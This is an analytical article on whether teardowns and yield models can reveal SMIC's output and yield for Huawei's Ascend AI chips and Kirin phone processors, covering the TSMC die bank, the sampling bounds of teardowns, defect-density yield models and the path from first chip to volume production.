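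A teardown does not easily reveal when TSMC made those dies. TSMC told Bloomberg that the samples appeared to contain the die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, "and not with a more recently manufactured die", and that it had since halted production. The date code on the package doesn't show when the die was made, because Huawei could package a 2024 die in 2025. If TSMC had unknowingly kept making the same design for another intermediary, the new dies would look the same under a microscope. In April 2025, Patel, Nishball and Xie mentioned a rumour in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Huawei was still getting wafers through another company, but they could not verify it.

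### The size of the die bank

Estimates of how many dies Huawei obtained this way range from about 2 million to about 3 million. The lower figure comes from *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made "more than 2 million" 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. This figure is a minimum, and the officials may have seen TSMC's own account of the affair.

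The higher figure comes from SemiAnalysis, where Patel, Nishball and Xie put the total at 2.9 million dies in April 2025. They also said Huawei had bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo. The analyst Lennart Heim also arrived at roughly 3 million dies, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. These figures are compatible with what the officials told CSIS.

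Converting a dollar amount into a number of dies requires a wafer price and a yield. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of this size, so 2.9 million good dies would need at least 36,000 wafers, at about $13,800 each. If 65% of the dies worked (an illustrative figure), TSMC would have supplied about 56,000 wafers at $9,000 each. At the same wafer price, a 60% yield would give over 200,000 fewer dies. The 2.9 million figure is therefore approximate, but an error of that size would not change the conclusion that the stock was very large.

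Huawei used the stock over several years. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected it to run out within nine months, while Epoch AI models it as running out by the end of 2026. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950 to use SMIC's N+3 process, so a TSMC die in an Ascend 950 would be a sign that Huawei had found another way to get TSMC dies.

### What the discovery did to estimates of SMIC

Before October 2024, analysts could treat each Ascend chip as a product of SMIC and use it to judge how well SMIC was doing. CSET did this with the 910B, which had 20 to 25 active cores, against 30 to 32 in the original 910. CSET proposed that SMIC's yield was so poor that Huawei had to disable faulty cores, or that Huawei had designed a smaller die to get more chips from SMIC's few wafers. In an example with six cores removed, it calculated a die of 422 mm² and 131 candidates per wafer instead of 120.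 The photographed die is 666 mm², which rules out the smaller die. Huawei may still have disabled faulty cores, but chipmakers do that with chips from every foundry. If the dies came from TSMC, the missing cores are evidence about TSMC's yield or Huawei's design, not about SMIC.

The same problem affects volume. In Patel and colleagues' figures for 2025, 653,000 of the Ascends were two-die 910Cs. Their combined totals for 2024 and 2025 would have required 2.0 to 2.2 million dies, depending on how many of the 2024 units were 910Cs. A stock of 2.9 million dies would cover that even if nearly a quarter were lost in packaging, so Ascend shipments in those two years are compatible with almost any SMIC output, including none. If the stock was 2 million, the officials' minimum, SMIC would have had to contribute some dies, but perhaps not many.

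An analyst who assumed that SMIC made every Ascend die could badly misjudge its yield. If SMIC had started 2,000 wafers a month for the 910B throughout 2024 (again an illustrative figure), those wafers would hold 1.92 million candidate dies. Crediting SMIC with all 507,000 of that year's Ascends would imply a yield of about 26%, but if three-quarters of the dies had come from TSMC, the true yield would be under 7%. Reported yields have the same problem. Asia Financial's *Four of Five Huawei AI Chips Defective as US Sanctions Bite* repeated a 20% figure for the 910B from TrendForce, a market research firm, on the understanding that SMIC made the chip. That figure could still be right for the dies SMIC did make, but the number of 910Bs on the market isn't evidence for it.

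After the discovery, some commentators drew the opposite conclusion. *Export control breach reveals China's continuing struggle to produce high-end semiconductors*, published by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, presents the TSMC die as a sign that the country could not yet make such chips independently. That is plausible, but the evidence does not establish it. Huawei would have had good reason to buy from TSMC even if SMIC's process worked fairly well, because every Ascend die from Taiwan left SMIC wafers free for phone processors and other companies' AI chips. The discovery removed a piece of evidence in SMIC's favour but did not show that SMIC had failed.

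The maker of some other Chinese chips is also uncertain. In August 2025 Kurnalsalts took apart the Kunpeng 930, Huawei's server processor. TrendForce's *Huawei’s 5nm Kunpeng 930 Leak Raises Big Question* (2025) found that some outlets attributed its computing dies to TSMC's 5 nm process and others to SMIC. Patel and colleagues believe TSMC made them. A cross-section could probably identify the maker, since SMIC's N+3 is clearly less dense than TSMC's 5 nm.

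An analyst also cannot assume from the export controls that a Chinese AI chip came from a Chinese foundry. Until 19 November 2026, TSMC could check a Chinese customer's design itself and, if the chip fell outside the American limits, make it without an individual licence. Some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until that date, according to a source with direct knowledge quoted in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). New American rules have closed this route, but chips that TSMC made earlier may remain on sale for some time, as the Kirin 9006C did.

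### How many samples would be enough

By April 2025 the American government, TechInsights and others had examined 910Bs and 910Cs, and Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote that "every single one used TSMC dies". Yet SemiAnalysis also believed that SMIC had begun to increase production of the 910B in the third quarter of 2024, and 3DTested reports an alleged output of hundreds of thousands of units by the first half of 2025. The teardown results are compatible with SMIC production on that scale, because a handful of samples can easily miss a large minority of the chips produced.

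The calculation is short. Let *p* be the share of accelerators whose dies came from somewhere other than TSMC. If a buyer picks *n* accelerators at random from a large population, the chance that all of them contain TSMC dies is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The usual 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

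If three randomly purchased Ascends all contain TSMC dies, that rules out only the possibility that more than 63% of Ascends had non-TSMC dies. If that were true, the three purchases would all contain TSMC dies less than one time in twenty.

| Random samples, all from TSMC | Share that could still come from elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

TechInsights' statement in October 2025 mentioned "multiple samples" of the 910C and described memory from two of them. Two random samples would be consistent with up to 78% of 910Cs coming from elsewhere. Even ten would be consistent with up to 26%, or about 170,000 of the 910Cs that Patel and colleagues expected for 2025. The size of the die bank is therefore stronger evidence than the teardowns for the claim that TSMC made the vast majority of Ascends. But a single TSMC die in a 910B was enough to prove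 that Huawei had a supply, whatever the share.

The bound also assumes random sampling, but foreign laboratories don't buy Ascends at random. They take what they can get, perhaps several accelerators from one seller or one server. Accelerators from the same batch probably contain dies from the same foundry, in which case ten of them provide little more evidence than one. The TechInsights samples had memory from different suppliers, which suggests that they did not all come from one batch but doesn't show how many batches they came from. Huawei may also have kept the accelerators with SMIC dies for its own cloud business or for particular customers, and an outside buyer couldn't tell.

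The timing of a sample also introduces bias. The 910Cs that TechInsights had in August 2025 came from the period when Huawei was using up its TSMC stock, so they are poor evidence about accelerators it packaged a year later. A laboratory could reduce these problems by buying from several sellers over many months and recording each package's date code. Ten accelerators collected that way would reveal much more about SMIC's share than ten from a single server.

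## Yield, and why a working chip cannot show it

A large random sample of Ascends would show what share of their dies SMIC made, but not how many dies SMIC threw away. Analysts need both, because yield, the share of chips that work, determines how many wafers a factory must start for each chip it sells.

### Where chips are lost

Chipmakers lose chips at four stages, each measured by its own yield. Line yield is the share of wafers that reach the end of the factory. Factories lose wafers when staff drop or scratch them, or when machines skip a step, repeat one or run the wrong recipe, according to Leachman's Berkeley lecture notes, *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (2014). Die yield is the share of dies on the surviving wafers that work when the factory tests them. Parametric yield is the share of those working dies that also meet the specification, since some compute correctly but run too slowly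 or use too much power. Package yield is the share of packaged parts that pass the final test.

Each test receives only what passed the one before, so the yields multiply:

$$Y_{\text{total}} = Y_{\text{line}} \times Y_{\text{die}} \times Y_{\text{parametric}} \times Y_{\text{package}}$$

With illustrative line, die, parametric and packaging yields of 95%, 45%, 85% and 90%, the total yield is 33%. The earlier formula for good dies includes only the first three. An analyst who enters a yield that already includes packaging, then subtracts packaging losses, counts those losses twice.

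Professionals also use "yield" for different stages of production. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Yield Enhancement* (2003), a chapter of the chip industry's joint planning document, covers only yield from testing dies on the wafer, not line, packaging or final-test yield.

A manufacturer's yield also depends on which chips it chooses to sell. In an example from the MIT lecture *Control of Manufacturing Processes* (Boning, 2008), about 30 of every 100 chips reach a customer, in three grades that run at 300, 350 and 400 MHz. Some of the other 70 don't work at all, some have memory too damaged to repair, and some run slower than 300 MHz. If the company found buyers for a 250 MHz grade, its yield would rise without any change in the factory.

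Factories test dies before packaging to avoid pairing good dies with bad ones, so the die yield normally counts once, however many dies go into the package. Squaring the die yield for an accelerator with two dies is therefore another mistake. At a 40% yield, a wafer with 80 candidate dies has 32 good ones, enough for 16 accelerators. If the packaging plant paired dies without testing them, only 16% of the 40 pairs would have two good dies, and the wafer would supply about six accelerators.

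### Why a purchased chip carries almost no information about yield

If two factories make the same chip, one with a yield of 10% and the other with a yield of 90%, the first sells eight of every 80 dies it makes and the second sells 72. Every die that either factory sells has passed the same tests, so a customer who buys one will almost certainly find that it works, whichever factory made it. The purchase therefore gives no reason to favour one yield over the other. Buying a thousand doesn't help, because they have all passed the tests too.

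Taking the chip apart doesn't help much either, because the flaws that lowered the yield are on the scrapped dies, which the factory keeps or destroys. Boning explains that a working die can also carry dust, because a particle causes a failure only if it breaks a connection or creates an unwanted one. But Ahmad and Wagner's published cross-sections of the Kirin 9030 are all less than 5 micrometres wide, far too small to count particles across a whole die.

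The sale of an accelerator is weak evidence against a terrible yield, because its price can cover the cost of many failed dies. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory. Suppose a SMIC wafer costs as much as $20,000 (an illustrative figure) and only 10% of its 143 candidate dies work. The wafer would still give 14 working dies, enough for seven accelerators with under $3,000 of silicon each. Huawei could afford that yield, but it would get few accelerators from each wafer.

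Chips with low yields have been sold before. Teaching slides by Baas, at the University of California, Davis, reproduce a 1994 list of processors with their estimated costs. The list gives Intel's Pentium a die of 296 mm², 40 dies per wafer and a yield of 9%, for a cost of $417 per good die. A customer could not have inferred that yield from a working Pentium.

### From flaws to a yield: the Poisson model

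When the yield is hidden, analysts can try to calculate it, usually starting from defect density. Leachman recommends defect density for comparing factories because die yield depends on die size as well as process quality.

Suppose a wafer of area *W* has *n* fatal flaws that fall at random. A given flaw misses a die of area *A* with probability 1 − *A*/*W*. All of them miss it with probability (1 − *A*/*W*)ⁿ. The number of flaws is the defect density *D* times the wafer's area, so *n* = *DW*. When the wafer is much larger than the die, the expression becomes

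$$Y = \left(1-\frac{A}{W}\right)^{DW} \approx e^{-AD}$$

This is the Poisson model, named after the probability distribution for rare, independent events. The product *AD* is the average number of fatal flaws per die. When it equals 1, the yield is still 37%, because some dies have two or three flaws and others have none.

Epoch AI uses the model to compare phone chips with accelerators. It assumes that 70% of Kirin 9020 dies work. The die is 137 mm², or 1.37 cm², so the defect density is

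$$D = \frac{-\ln 0.70}{1.37} = 0.26 \text{ per cm}^2$$

An 800 mm² die on the same process would have 8 × 0.26 = 2.08 fatal flaws on average, and its yield would be e^(−2.08), or 12%. A process that works well enough for phone chips can therefore be poor for large AI chips.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 70%. In this model, the large die's yield is the small die's yield raised to the ratio of their areas, here 800 ÷ 137 = 5.8. The 800 mm² die would yield 19% if the Kirin's yield were 75%, and less than 2% if it were 50%. The processes also differ, since SMIC made the Kirin 9020 on N+2 and the Ascend 950 uses N+3.

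In this model, SMIC's extra patterning steps matter because, as Leachman points out, defect densities from separate steps add up, so the overall yield is the product of the yields of the steps. If one more printing pass added 0.01 fatal flaws per cm², it would reduce the number of good 665 mm² dies by about 6% and the number of good phone chips by between 1% and 2%. Engineers can count many of the passes in a cross-section, but they cannot see how many flaws each one added.

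### Flaws that cluster

The Poisson model assumes that flaws land independently of one another. Real flaws tend to cluster, for instance when a machine sheds a burst of particles. *The Impact of Clustered Defect Distributions in IC Fabrication* describes clustering as widely reported and as invalidating the Poisson assumption. Clustering raises the yield for a given number of flaws, because several flaws on one die spoil only that die. In an example from UMBC's *Economics*, a set of lecture slides on chip testing, a wafer of 22 dies has 12 good dies (55%) when the flaws are scattered and 17 (77%) when they are clustered.

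Murphy (1964), in *Cost-size optima of monolithic integrated circuits*, was the first to deal with the problem. He let the defect density vary from chip to chip and averaged the Poisson yield over that variation. This requires assuming a distribution of densities. Murphy's well-known formula uses a triangular distribution, in which the average density is the most common and densities further from it are rarer. Stapper (1991), in *On Murphy's yield integral*, showed that the triangle was unnecessary as a stand-in for the bell curve, because the bell curve has an exact solution, and discussed why the formula eventually fell out of use. R. B. Seeds proposed an exponential distribution, in which low densities are the most common.

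Most of the industry settled on a more flexible distribution, the gamma, which leads to the negative binomial model:

$$Y = \left(1+\frac{AD}{\alpha}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

The extra number, α, measures clustering, with a smaller α meaning tighter clusters. According to Leachman, the formula is nearly the same as the Poisson model when α is 10 or more, close to Murphy's at 5 and close to Seeds's at 1. Baas gives α as about 3 for modern processes. The American industry adopted the formula in its 1997 roadmap, according to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest.

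If defects cluster with α = 2 in Epoch AI's example, a 70% yield at 137 mm² implies a defect density of 0.285, slightly higher than before, because some flaws land on dies that other flaws have already ruined. The 800 mm² die then has 2.28 flaws on average and a yield of (1 + 1.14)^(−2), or 22%. The same phone chip and assumed yield now imply nearly twice as many working large dies as before.

Leachman's notes suggest that 22% is the more realistic figure. The Poisson model is accurate when a die averages less than one fatal flaw, but it underestimates the yield of larger dies. The Kirin is within the accurate range at 0.36 flaws, while the 800 mm² die is well outside it at about two.

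Many losses come from causes other than random flaws, such as badly aligned layers or films that are uneven near the edge of the wafer. Leachman calls these losses systematic and multiplies the Poisson yield by a separate factor to account for them. In a survey of five chipmakers in 2002 and 2003, Leachman and Neil Berglund split the losses on 11 devices into random and systematic, and systematic losses were larger in eight. To compare companies, they assumed that half of a product's losses were systematic and unrelated to die size. If that were true of the Kirin, the 800 mm² die would have a yield of 27%.

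The table below applies each model to the same starting point, a 137 mm² die with a 70% yield.

| Model | 400 mm² die | 665 mm² die | 800 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 35% | 18% | 12% |
| Murphy | 38% | 22% | 17% |
| Negative binomial, α = 3 | 39% | 24% | 19% |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | 41% | 26% | 22% |
| Seeds (α = 1) | 44% | 32% | 29% |
| Poisson, half the losses systematic | 48% | 33% | 27% |

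The models differ by a factor of 1.4 for the smaller Ascend die and 2.4 for the largest. SMIC's engineers can measure α from their own wafers, but outsiders cannot, and Leachman notes that die yield and die area alone do not show which α to use. An estimate of Ascend output extrapolated from a phone chip is therefore uncertain by a factor of nearly two, even if the yield figure for the phone chip is exactly right.

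### Huawei's smaller dies

Hardware gives some indirect clues about yield, and die size is the easiest to measure. Epoch AI explains the Ascend 950's smaller logic dies as Huawei's attempt to improve yield, which fits the Poisson model. At 0.26 flaws per cm², the model gives a yield of 18% for the 910C's 665 mm² die and 35% for the 950's 400 mm² die. A wafer would produce 14 good dies of the larger size, enough for seven accelerators, or 50 of the smaller, enough for 25. Each new accelerator contains less silicon, but the area of good silicon per wafer still more than doubles.

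This clue is ambiguous because smaller dies also increase output on good processes. At 0.1 flaws per cm², the yields would be 51% for the larger die and 67% for the smaller one, and the smaller die would still give about 40% more good silicon per wafer, partly because small rectangles fit a circle better. A company short of wafers would want that gain even if its foundry's process were excellent.

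Huawei could also have shrunk the die for other reasons. N+3 is 22% denser than N+2, so a 665 mm² design moved from N+2 to N+3 would occupy about 545 mm² with nothing removed. According to Epoch AI, a purported image of the 950PR, the version with slower memory, shows what look like separate input and output dies beside the logic dies. If Huawei moved those circuits off the main die, that would explain part of the reduction. But Huawei also added hardware to make the 950 easier to program, which takes up space.

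Designers also must choose a die's size long before a factory makes it in quantity, so the 400 mm² die is evidence of the yield Huawei expected when it designed the chip. SMIC's yield may since have been higher or lower. Epoch AI expects Huawei to need larger dies, more dies per package or both to meet its 2028 targets, and a return to very large dies would suggest that Huawei had become more confident in SMIC's process.

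### Disabled cores and spare circuits

Accelerators contain many identical cores, so a manufacturer can switch off a faulty core and still sell the die, which can greatly increase yield. The 910B's die, for example, measures 665 mm² and has 25 AI cores. Suppose the cores cover 400 mm² of it (an illustrative figure). At 0.26 flaws per cm², each core has about a 4% chance of being faulty, and the chance that all 25 work is 35%. The other 265 mm² is free of fatal flaws on half of the dies, so 18% of the dies are perfect. If Huawei accepts any die with at least 20 working cores, almost every die without a fatal flaw in that other area qualifies, and the yield from the same wafer rises to 50%.

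A 910B with 20 active cores has five inactive ones, but under these assumptions only about 0.3% of the sellable dies would have five faulty cores, while about three-quarters would have one or none. Nearly all the 20-core chips would contain working cores that Huawei had switched off so that every unit met the same specification. The number of active cores therefore shows where Huawei set its threshold but gives little idea of how many cores failed. Huawei might also limit the number of active cores to save power, or to keep a cheaper model from competing with a more expensive one.

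Spare circuits work in a similar way. Memory cells are the smallest and most tightly packed structures on a die. Designers expect some to fail, so they add extra cells and switch them in for the broken ones, as Boning describes. A die with a large cache can therefore survive flaws that the simple formulas count as fatal, so its yield will be higher than its area suggests. Spare cells on an Ascend show only that Huawei follows normal practice, since chipmakers with excellent processes include them too.

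### What the graded variants show

Sorting imperfect dies into lower-grade products is called binning, and Huawei appears to do a lot of it. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, an October 2026 SemiAnalysis article, Shan and Patel found many variants of the 950PR and 950DT with different core counts, cache sizes and memory stack heights. The 910B also came in versions named B1 to B4. Shan and Patel explain that only some dies and memory stacks meet the target, because others are defective or perform poorly, so Huawei grades both and pairs weaker memory with weaker logic. By their account, Nvidia grades only the logic.

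This is better evidence of imperfect yield than a single chip with disabled cores, since sorting parts into so many grades makes little sense unless the parts vary. But Shan and Patel think some of the variants are simulated or exist only for testing, and some may be aimed at particular customers. A list of names also doesn't include quantities, so a grade could account for half of Huawei's sales or for a few boards in a laboratory. The 910B's grades may describe TSMC's wafers, since TSMC made many of its dies.

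In the 25-core example, if Huawei left every working core switched on, it would sell about 106 chips with 24 active cores for every 100 with 25. A buyer who knew this ratio could calculate the 4% core failure rate and, from that, the defect density.

The mix of grades sold is much better evidence of a low defect density than of a high one. A company can sell a perfect die as a lower grade when customers want the cheaper product, but it cannot sell a faulty die as a perfect one. If Huawei sold several grades and most of the chips were fully enabled, that would be good evidence of a low defect density in the cores. If most were low-grade, the cause could be faulty dies or weak demand for the top model. Even complete sales figures would omit the dies that Huawei scrapped because of flaws outside the cores.

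### Early failures

Chips that pass every test sometimes fail soon afterwards, and frequent early failures are weak evidence of a low yield. *Exploiting defect clustering for yield and reliability prediction* used data on 77,000 IBM microprocessors from burn-in, a period of running chips under stress to expose weak ones. Good dies with many faulty neighbours on the wafer failed early more often than good dies with few. A factory with a low yield should therefore produce more chips that fail early, unless it screens them out before sale.

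Faulty chips that slip past the tests are also related to yield. If the tests catch a share *T* of all faults and the faults are independent, the share of bad chips among those that pass is

$$1 - Y^{\,1-T}$$

If tests catch 99% of faults, about 0.36% of the chips that pass are bad when the yield is 70%, and 1.7% when it is 18%. A cloud company with 100,000 Ascends could easily measure that difference. But if the factory with the 18% yield had tests that caught 99.8% of faults, only 0.34% of its passing chips would be bad, and the customer could not tell it from the better factory. De Sousa's *On Defect Level Estimation and the Clustering Effect* finds that clustered faults are easier to detect, so fewer bad chips get through, which makes yield even harder to infer. Memory, packaging and cooling also cause failures, and a foreign laboratory with a handful of accelerators has far too few to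 measure any of this.

### Why a yield figure goes stale

Yields usually start low and rise as engineers find the causes of failure. In Leachman and Berglund's survey, the first company to start a 180 nm wafer did so in May 1999. The first to cut losses on a 50 mm² die to 50% did so 24 months after that date, and the first to cut them to 20% did so 36 months after May 1999. Neither was necessarily the company that started first. On average, companies at that node cut their losses by 6.5% a month, with a range from 2.1% to 12%.

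Those rates show how quickly a yield figure can go out of date. A process with a 40% yield today loses 60% of its chips. After a year at the average rate, it would lose 27%, for a yield of 73%. The yield would be 53% at the slowest rate and 87% at the fastest. The rates come from old processes and a small die, so they are only a rough guide to SMIC. But Huawei has been selling phones with N+3 chips since November 2025, so a yield figure from that launch is now more than a year old and could be far too low.

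Large dies gain the most from this learning. If SMIC halved its defect density from 0.26 to 0.13, the Poisson yield of the Kirin 9020 would rise from 70% to 84%, while the yield of a 665 mm² die would rise from 18% to 42%. A wafer that had supplied seven 910Cs would then supply nearly 17, without any new machines.

Production volume helps because it gives engineers more failed dies to study. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's phones ship in the tens of millions, which is useful practice for a difficult process. But *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that improvements came from deliberate work on yield, not automatically from volume. Bohn (1995) found that random variation in semiconductor plants made it hard to tell whether a change had helped, and that the size of this problem differed four- to tenfold between plants. An analyst therefore can't use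 a standard curve to infer SMIC's yield from the number of wafers it has processed.

Companies that compare yields over time account for the age of each process. In April 2025, TSMC compared the defect density of its new N2 process with those of N3, N5 and N7 at the same stage of development, and N2's was the lowest, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. N2 was then two quarters from mass production, so comparing it with the mature N7 line of 2025 would have made it look worse than it was. Comparing SMIC's newest process with TSMC's oldest 7 nm lines has the same flaw.

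Yield is also specific to a factory. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that some of what engineers learn applies only to the plant where they develop a process, and the company loses that knowledge when it moves the process elsewhere. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group at the Chinese government's direction. Hua Hong's first wafers will probably have a lower yield than SMIC's, even with the same recipe.

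## Volume production, as distinct from a first working chip

A plant that has just taken over another company's process, as Hua Hong is doing with SMIC's, can make a working chip long before it can make enough to supply a phone maker. Teardowns often examine a process during this interval because laboratories most want the first chip from a new node. In two of the best-known teardowns of new nodes, the chip came from a cryptocurrency miner, and in a third it came from a single model of laptop.

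### From test chip to volume

Chipmakers have no agreed definition of volume production, but most processes go through similar stages. The factory first prints test chips, simple circuits such as memory arrays, to see whether the process works and what goes wrong. In risk production, a customer starts wafers of a real design before the foundry has finished qualifying the process, accepting that yield may be poor or the recipe may change. The customer then sells a first product. During the ramp, the factory adds machines and starts more wafers each month, until its output is large, steady and cheap enough for ordinary products.

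| Stage | What an outsider can buy | What must improve before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Test chips | Nothing | Yield, often from near zero |
| Risk production | Usually nothing | Yield on full-size designs, reliability |
| First product | One or two models, often with a small or expensive chip | Cost of each working chip |
| Ramp | More models, often with shortages | Machine time per wafer, supply of memory and packaging |
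| Volume | Many models at ordinary prices | Yield and cost, which usually keep improving |

Each extra printing pass takes up time on a lithography machine, so the same machines finish fewer wafers. Increasing production is also slow because a wafer on an advanced process takes roughly three months to go through the factory, so engineers who change an early step may wait weeks or months to see the effect on finished chips. Even if the factory has excellent yield, phones can't reach shops if the memory or packaging is missing.

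Working samples of a chip can exist a year before the product is released. On 13 October 2026, Xu Songyu, who runs product management for Huawei's phone chips, told reporters that the company already had the 2027 Kirin and that tests were going as expected, according to *从回归到持续迭代* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻.

### Intel's 10 nm process

Intel (2018) told investors in April that it was shipping 10 nm products in low volume and that volume production would move to 2019. Its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said yields were improving more slowly than expected. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019* attributed the problem to defects from multi-patterning, the technique SMIC also relies on.

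In June, TechInsights' *Intel 10nm Logic Process Analysis* (2018) reported a teardown of one of those low-volume products, a laptop processor code-named Cannon Lake. The gate pitch was 54 nm, down from 70 nm on the previous node, and the finest metal pitch was 36 nm, down from 52 nm. The logic density was 100.8 million transistors per mm². According to AnandTech's *Intel's 10nm Cannon Lake Silicon Design*, this matched Intel's own figure, which came from the 60/40 formula that Bohr had revived. The process had therefore met its density target at a time when Intel couldn't make chips with it in volume.

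AnandTech's *Intel's 10nm Cannon Lake and Core i3-8121U Deep Dive Review* found only one laptop that used the chip, a version of a Lenovo model for the Chinese market, and Intel had disabled the chip's graphics unit. This was probably not ordinary binning, because no better version was on sale. The disabled unit suggests that Intel was struggling to make that part of the die, although a design fault could have the same effect.

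In April 2019, Intel (2019) expected its "first high-volume 10nm processor", Ice Lake, to be in shops for the holiday season, 18 months after the Cannon Lake teardown. The process took longer to become Intel's main one. In July 2021, chief executive Pat Gelsinger announced that Intel was making more 10 nm wafers than 14 nm wafers, according to HotHardware's *Intel 10nm Fab Capacity Outpaces 14nm*. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Q2 2021* (2021) adds that the cost of 10 nm manufacturing had fallen by 45% in a year. An analyst who used the density measured in the teardown to date this shift to 10 nm would have been about three years early.

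### New processes in cryptocurrency miners

On 30 June 2022, Samsung (2022) announced "initial production" on its 3 nm process, the first to use gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel on all sides instead of three. It planned to make chips for high-performance, low-power computing first and phone processors later. A year later, according to DIGITIMES, TechInsights found the process in the Whatsminer M56S++, a cryptocurrency miner from the Chinese company MicroBT, and called its chip the first commercial product with such transistors.

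Shilov's *Samsung's First 3nm GAA Chip Found in Cryptominer* reports that no other chip designer had confirmed using the process by then. It also says Samsung had officially begun "high-volume production" a year earlier, though Samsung had announced only initial production. TechInsights' *MicroBT KF1978E Whatsminer M56S++ Samsung SF3E Process Flow Analysis* describes SF3E as the first gate-all-around process in high-volume manufacture. Samsung had by then told investors that it was mass-producing 3 nm chips "with stable yields". These claims may all have been true, but the teardown showed only that Samsung had made enough small chips for one model of miner.

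Shilov explains that miners suit a new process because their chips are small and repeat the same simple logic, with very little memory. Suppose a process has one fatal flaw per cm², about four times the density that Epoch AI's assumptions imply for the Kirin 9020. In the Poisson model, 82% of mining dies with an illustrative size of 20 mm² would work, and each wafer would supply about 2,800 working dies. Only 25% of 140 mm² phone processors would work, and a factory would need about ten wafers to get one good 665 mm² Ascend die. A process can therefore be good enough for a commercial miner but almost useless for AI accelerators.

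SMIC's 7 nm process also appeared first in a miner. In July 2022 TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* described it as the most advanced SMIC product the firm had seen. Asia Times found that ComputeNorth, an American supplier, had already advertised the miner in April 2021 as using "the latest SMIC 7nm chip". Clarke, in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip*, added that people in the industry had long known of tape-outs (finished designs sent to the factory) on the process. A teardown date is therefore only the latest possible date for a first product.

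TechInsights called the miner chip a "low-volume production product" and a possible step towards a true 7 nm process with dense memory cells as well as dense logic, according to *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs* (2022). A mining chip contains too little memory to show whether SMIC could make the dense caches a phone processor needs. In *SMIC’s Next Generation Process*, Abt expected SMIC's production capability to be "very limited" because 7 nm chips are difficult to make without EUV. This inference was reasonable, but it came from general knowledge of the industry, and no measurement of the die supported or contradicted it.

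The next teardown answered the memory question. Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, launched by surprise in late August 2023, contained the Kirin 9000S. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process Advanced CMOS Essentials* identified the process as SMIC's second-generation 7 nm. SMIC had gone from an advertised miner to a flagship phone processor in about 29 months, or 13 months counting from the miner's teardown.

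### A hundred million Kirin devices

SMIC's small dies did reach volume. At Huawei's October 2026 briefing, its first on its chips in six years, Xu announced that shipments of products with Kirin chips had passed 100 million since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026). The Chinese term Huawei used, 终端产品, means devices of any kind, so the total is not limited to phones. It may also include some older chips from TSMC, since the Qingyun L540 laptop, which uses the 2020 Kirin 9006C, went on sale in late 2023.

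The figure is Huawei's own, and some shipped devices may still be with retailers. Market data give a rough check. Xinhua's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) cites the research firm IDC, which found that Huawei's phone shipments grew by 19.4% in the year to the second quarter of 2026 and that it led the Chinese market with a 22.6% share. If phone shipments in China totalled 60 million that quarter (an illustrative figure), Huawei supplied between 13 and 14 million. Xu's total requires an average of only 8 million devices a quarter. Some Huawei phones may use other companies' processors, but the gap is wide enough that the two figures are consistent.

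Dividing the total by the number of dies per wafer gives a rough wafer count. A wafer holds about 450 dies of 140 mm², so 100 million chips would need at least 222,000 wafers even if every die worked. Spread over the roughly 37 months between the Mate 60 Pro and the briefing, that is about 5,900 wafers a month. At a 70% yield it would be 8,500, and at 40% nearly 15,000. Cheaper phones probably have smaller dies, which would lower all three figures. Even so, SMIC clearly ran the process at thousands of wafers a month for years, which nobody could have concluded from the first Kirin 9000S.

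Huawei's volume is evidence that SMIC had enough wafers and that Huawei could bear the cost, but it doesn't establish that the yield was good. Huawei had lost access to TSMC, so it had reason to accept yields that Intel would have rejected. Intel could delay its 10 nm process because it had profitable 14 nm chips to sell in the meantime.

It is also weak evidence about AI chips. The 317,000 wafers that would supply 100 million Kirins at a 70% yield would supply only about 2.3 million 910Cs, even with unlimited memory, because the Poisson yield for the 910C at the same defect density is 18%. Most of the Kirins probably also came from N+2, the process that Ahmad and Wagner give for the 9000S, 9010 and 9020, so they provide less evidence about N+3 and the Ascend 950.

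### Evidence that would show volume

The range of products is probably the easiest sign to check. According to 凤凰网, Huawei now uses Kirin chips in its cheaper nova and Enjoy lines as well as its Mate and Pura flagships. If a wafer costs $10,000 (an illustrative figure), each good 140 mm² die costs $111 at a 20% yield and $32 at 70%. A company that was short of chips, or that paid $111 for each, would keep them for its most expensive models, which can absorb the cost. Selling them in cheaper phones suggests that supply has improved, although Huawei could also be accepting losses or using a smaller die. Intel's 10 nm process, which was used in one laptop model in 2018, would have failed this test, as would Samsung's 3 nm process in 2023.

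Date codes show how long production has lasted. If a factory packaged a chip evenly over a year, five randomly chosen phones would have codes from five different weeks about 82% of the time. If it made the chip in one short run, the codes would be close together. Old codes in a new product indicate a stockpile, as with the Kirin 9006C. Ahmad and Wagner found a CXMT memory package from week 45 of 2025 (3 to 9 November) in a Mate 80 Pro Max, which went on sale that month. This suggests that Huawei was using memory almost as soon as it arrived, but a code dates only its own part, so it doesn't show when the processor beneath the memory was made.

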